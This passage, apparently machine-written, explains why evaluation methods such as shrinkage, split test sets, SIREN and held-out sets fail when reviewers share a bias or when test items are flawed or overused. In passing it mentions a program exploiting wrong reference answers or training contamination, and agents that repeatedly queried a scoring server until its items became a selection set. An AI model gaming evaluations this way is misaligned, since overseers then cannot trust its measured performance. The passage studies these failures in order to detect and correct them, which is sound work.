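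Shrinkage fails here because the reviewers share a bias toward polish, and the team mistakes part of that bias for quality. The team would estimate a reliability of 0.38 from the reviewers' agreement, but on average only 0.21 of a lead in score reflects a real difference in quality. Averaging more reviews gives polish more influence on the final choice, and staged reviewing can do the same.

Splitting a test set has the same limit. If some reference answers are wrong, or the model saw the questions during training, both halves will contain the same kind of flaw, and a program that exploits it will do well on both. SIREN and the methods for inference on winners correct for luck in choosing among candidates, but not for a test that measures the wrong thing. SIREN also starts only after the search has finished, so it doesn't assess how well a new search would do.

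A held-out set can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a team checks hundreds of winners on the same items and keeps adjusting its method, those items become a selection set, as they did for the agents that could query Anthropic's scoring server without limit. One rule that slows this down, called the Ladder, was designed for online competitions. It updates a team's published score only when a new entry beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, which hides small differences that might be luck.

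If the reviewers share a bias, the team needs a second evaluation with different errors. New reviewers who don't favor polish would give the winners an average score of 5.7, and the gap from the original panel's scores would reveal the bias. A small experiment on each finalist could also reveal it, provided that a polished description doesn't make the experiment look better too.
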